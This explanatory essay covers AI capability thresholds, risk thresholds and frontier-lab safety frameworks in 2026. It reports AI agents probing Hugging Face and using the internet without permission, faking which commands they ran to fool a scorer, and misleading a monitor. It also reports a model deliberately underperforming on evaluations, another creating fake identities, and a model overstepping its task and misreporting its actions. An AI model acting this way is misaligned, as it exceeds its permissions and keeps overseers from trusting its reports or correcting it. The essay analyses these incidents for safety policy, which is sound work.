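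However, OpenAI had missed several chances to act. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's agents were looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face as early as May. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. More alerts will help only if people are willing to interrupt expensive work to respond to them.

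Monitoring can also fail when it relies on what a model writes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, doubts that later warnings will be as clear. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in about 7% of the records she and her colleagues studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, but the same methods could deceive a person reading the records. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had tried. She expected that within six months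 the leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company, and then perhaps recruit the company's newer models.

That forecast depends on agents gaining a lasting aim that they did not clearly have in July. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, likewise calls the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The developers have a good case that they can prevent the same failures from recurring. They have much less evidence that their new precautions would stop agents that were trying to hide, because the agents in July mostly were not.

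## How capability thresholds relate to risk

Isolation and monitoring are expensive, so developers have to decide which models need them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Developers usually decide by setting a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. For example, a company might require extra protection against theft for any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

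Developers base thresholds on capability because they can test it before anything goes wrong. A company can give a model 100 hacking problems and count how many it solves. To estimate the model's risk, the company would also have to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often it will attack something unprompted, how often the safeguards will fail and how much damage will follow. Much of the evidence on those questions becomes available only after harm has occurred.

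### The main frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes safety goals for itself, recommendations for the industry, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from its models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to.

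The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still uses capability thresholds. One concerns help with producing new chemical or biological weapons, and another AI that automates AI research. In April Anthropic explained that the second refers to AI that doubles the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not AI that doubles the productivity of its researchers.

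OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. *High* capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines two ways a model can reach the Critical level for hacking. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches this single threshold, OpenAI has to guard against both misuse by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

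Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, most of them concern misuse. The company also described an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

The European Union's AI Act uses computing power instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These rules measure risk indirectly, because they treat computing power as a sign of ability and ability as a sign of risk. OpenAI follows the legal computing thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its separate Preparedness Framework does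 not depend on them.

| Framework | Human misuse | Autonomous behaviour | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research | Yes, and its Risk Reports assess it separately |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; hacking | AI that improves AI; unauthorised hacking by the model | Always at Critical, only partly at High |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation | AI research; undermining human control | Large-scale use, for the AI research levels |
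| EU | One computing threshold for all risks | The same threshold | Mostly not, if the company never puts the model on the market |
| California | One computing threshold for all risks | The same threshold | Yes, for large developers |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats internal use unevenly at its High capability level. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, the framework requires protection against theft for models with High ability in biology, but requires safeguards against misuse only when outsiders can use the model. For High ability in hacking, it probably also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour if the company uses the model internally on a large scale. For High ability to improve AI, it requires only protection against theft, although most of the danger from this ability would arise inside the company.

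### Two models with the same ability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts a capability threshold with a *risk threshold*, which states directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage.

Models that meet the same capability threshold can pose very different risks. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking. Each succeeds in half of the intrusions it attempts, and a successful intrusion does $1 million of damage on average. The risks they pose can still differ because the models differ in their reach, their propensity to attack without permission, and their safeguards.

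| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year with access to outside systems | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of those tasks in which it attempts an intrusion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 5 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 50% | 90% |
| Attempts that continue | 50 | 0.5 |
| Expected damage a year | $25 million | $250,000 |

Model A's expected harm is a hundred times Model B's, although both models would get the same score on a test of hacking ability. A risk threshold of $1 million a year would allow Model B and forbid Model A. The same calculation works for misuse if the second row gives the share of tasks in which a *user* attempts an intrusion.

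In practice, nobody would know the numbers in the table so exactly. Suppose Model B's developer runs it on 10,000 test tasks and sees no attempted intrusions. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which is 12 times the rate in the table. That estimate also assumes the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests. Measuring how well the model hacks takes far fewer trials, because successes on hard problems are not rare.

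For this reason Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise. Companies should first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose their capability thresholds, and then make most decisions by those thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could rely on them more directly.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related idea as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. Better models widen the gap only if control improves more slowly than ability, though a gap that stays the same size may already be too wide. Nobody can calculate the gap because the two quantities have no agreed unit, but it is a way of organising questions.

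### When inability stops being an argument

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do the harm in question. A model that cannot write a working attack program won't help with that kind of attack even if someone steals it, its filters fail or it has a strong tendency to misbehave. This argument doesn't require predicting what people or models will do, as arguments from good behaviour or monitoring do.

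If a model is safe only because it lacks a dangerous ability, that safety lasts only until its successors gain the ability. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. Six months later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

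A developer then has to argue that the model would not do the harm, or that safeguards would stop it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic combines several such arguments. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing precautions would probably prevent most of the catastrophes it could cause. The first claim is a narrower version of the inability argument: the models may be able to do damage but probably can't do much of it unnoticed. Anthropic says this could be wrong if the models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or if the relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

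An inability argument can also be wrong from the start, because a test shows only what a model did under that test's conditions. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, or collecting many answers and keeping the best (*best-of-N*).

Best-of-N, which means making many attempts and keeping the best, can greatly raise a model's success rate. If a model solves a hacking problem on 5% of its attempts, it will probably fail a test that allows only one. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. An attacker can easily use this method when success is obvious, as it is when a break-in works. It helps much less in biology, where somebody has to recognise the right answer among 50 or try them all in a laboratory. A better scaffold can raise the success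 rate by a similar amount.

Developers can leave a safety margin for this, but they have to guess its size. Anthropic's early policy called for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. The company later said that its tests in one subject had not been designed to leave that room, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. OpenAI also left a margin when it tightened controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, and this caution turned out to be justified.

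A model might also hide what it can do. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a less capable model, though the result does not show that Astra hides its ability when nobody asks it to. In the Singapore Consensus (2026), Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues prioritize developing evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

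Developers who underestimate a model's capabilities can fail to monitor it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The release decisions of 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company still released it, as GPT-6 Astra, two days after announcing the classification. Crossing the threshold delayed parts of the work and led OpenAI to add safeguards, restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to selected users and require an alignment test before internal use.

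OpenAI found that Astra was both more capable and better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company built a simulation in which models faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A threshold based only on ability would rank Astra as the more dangerous of the two, even though it behaved better in this test.

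*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a different set of tests, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The two sets of tests gave opposite results on whether Astra's propensity to attack had gone up or down, so a developer could reach either conclusion by choosing its test.

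Propensity did lead OpenAI to cancel the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, a month before it was due. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model tended to go further than people had asked without checking back for instructions.

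A capability threshold would not have detected either problem. A model can become more deceptive without getting better at hacking, biology or AI research. OpenAI plans to keep using the same base model for later versions and improve their behavior, so it does not see the underlying ability as the obstacle. The model's weights also still exist after the cancellation, so the dangers of theft and misuse by employees remain.

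The Chinese company Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training, The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot had a good reason to change the training and not just add a filter. As Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, it published the weights in November, which ended its control over how people use the model. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

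The reduction was still small compared with the improvement since the previous model. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. In practice, the model will fail at some problems however many times it tries. The result suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which no company would want to remove. Both the filtered and unfiltered versions would have exceeded a threshold set anywhere between 33% and 81%.

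According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

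The withdrawal is hard to judge as a safety measure without knowing what the government was measuring. A withdrawal reduces misuse by customers, including misuse that nobody has noticed yet, but it takes the model away from people using it for defence. With a published threshold, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what would lead to a withdrawal, and other people could have judged whether the rule made sense.

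In its most recent delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company wanted better protection against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The model's ability presumably made the protection necessary, but the company could end the delay by improving protection without making the model less capable.

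### Acting on capability alone

The main argument for considering only capability is that the other factors can change suddenly. If criminals stole Model B, they could remove its safeguards and tell it to attack, and the hundredfold difference between the two models would disappear. Only a limit on capability would still protect people. The same is true if a company publishes the weights or a customer builds a much better scaffold.

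Timing is another advantage. Before training begins, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a government can require precautions before a dangerous model exists. Evidence about propensity comes later, followed by evidence about how people use the model.

A capability rule also leaves a company less room to justify a release. Jackson points out that companies gain a great deal from selling the best model. An estimate of overall risk depends on many judgements, and a company with that incentive could make each of them slightly too favourable. A capability rule reduces this problem but does not remove it, as Anthropic's difficulty with its threshold for AI research shows.

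Restricting Models A and B alike has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that limiting Astra's abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix weaknesses. And if Model B's developer faces the same restrictions despite the extra care that made its model safer, it may decide to spend less on alignment and monitoring.

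Thresholds based on computing power are especially crude. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 3 × 10²³ after five years, well below the EU's threshold. Governments can lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover many more models, most of them harmless.

The more serious objection to capability thresholds is that some of the worst deployments involve systems below any threshold likely to be set. A missile-warning program that raises false alarms can be dangerous without being unusually capable. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency described in November used large numbers of cheap models.

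The clearest example is the Hugging Face incident, in which the models that broke in were below Critical, the level at which OpenAI required safeguards throughout development. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, was not involved. Much of the danger came from the models' instructions, weak safeguards and internet access. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule still uses a capability threshold, but one lower than Critical, and it also depends on whether the model has access to tools.

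It is more sensible to use a capability threshold to trigger further checks than to treat it as a verdict on whether a model is safe. Once a model reached a certain ability, its developer would have to examine what the model tends to do, what it can affect and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI moved further in this direction in the autumn, when it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

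Even with a safety case, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI wants compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Koessler and colleagues currently favour capability thresholds for most decisions, but they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit on risk, because most of the people who would bear the harm are not the company's customers or shareholders.
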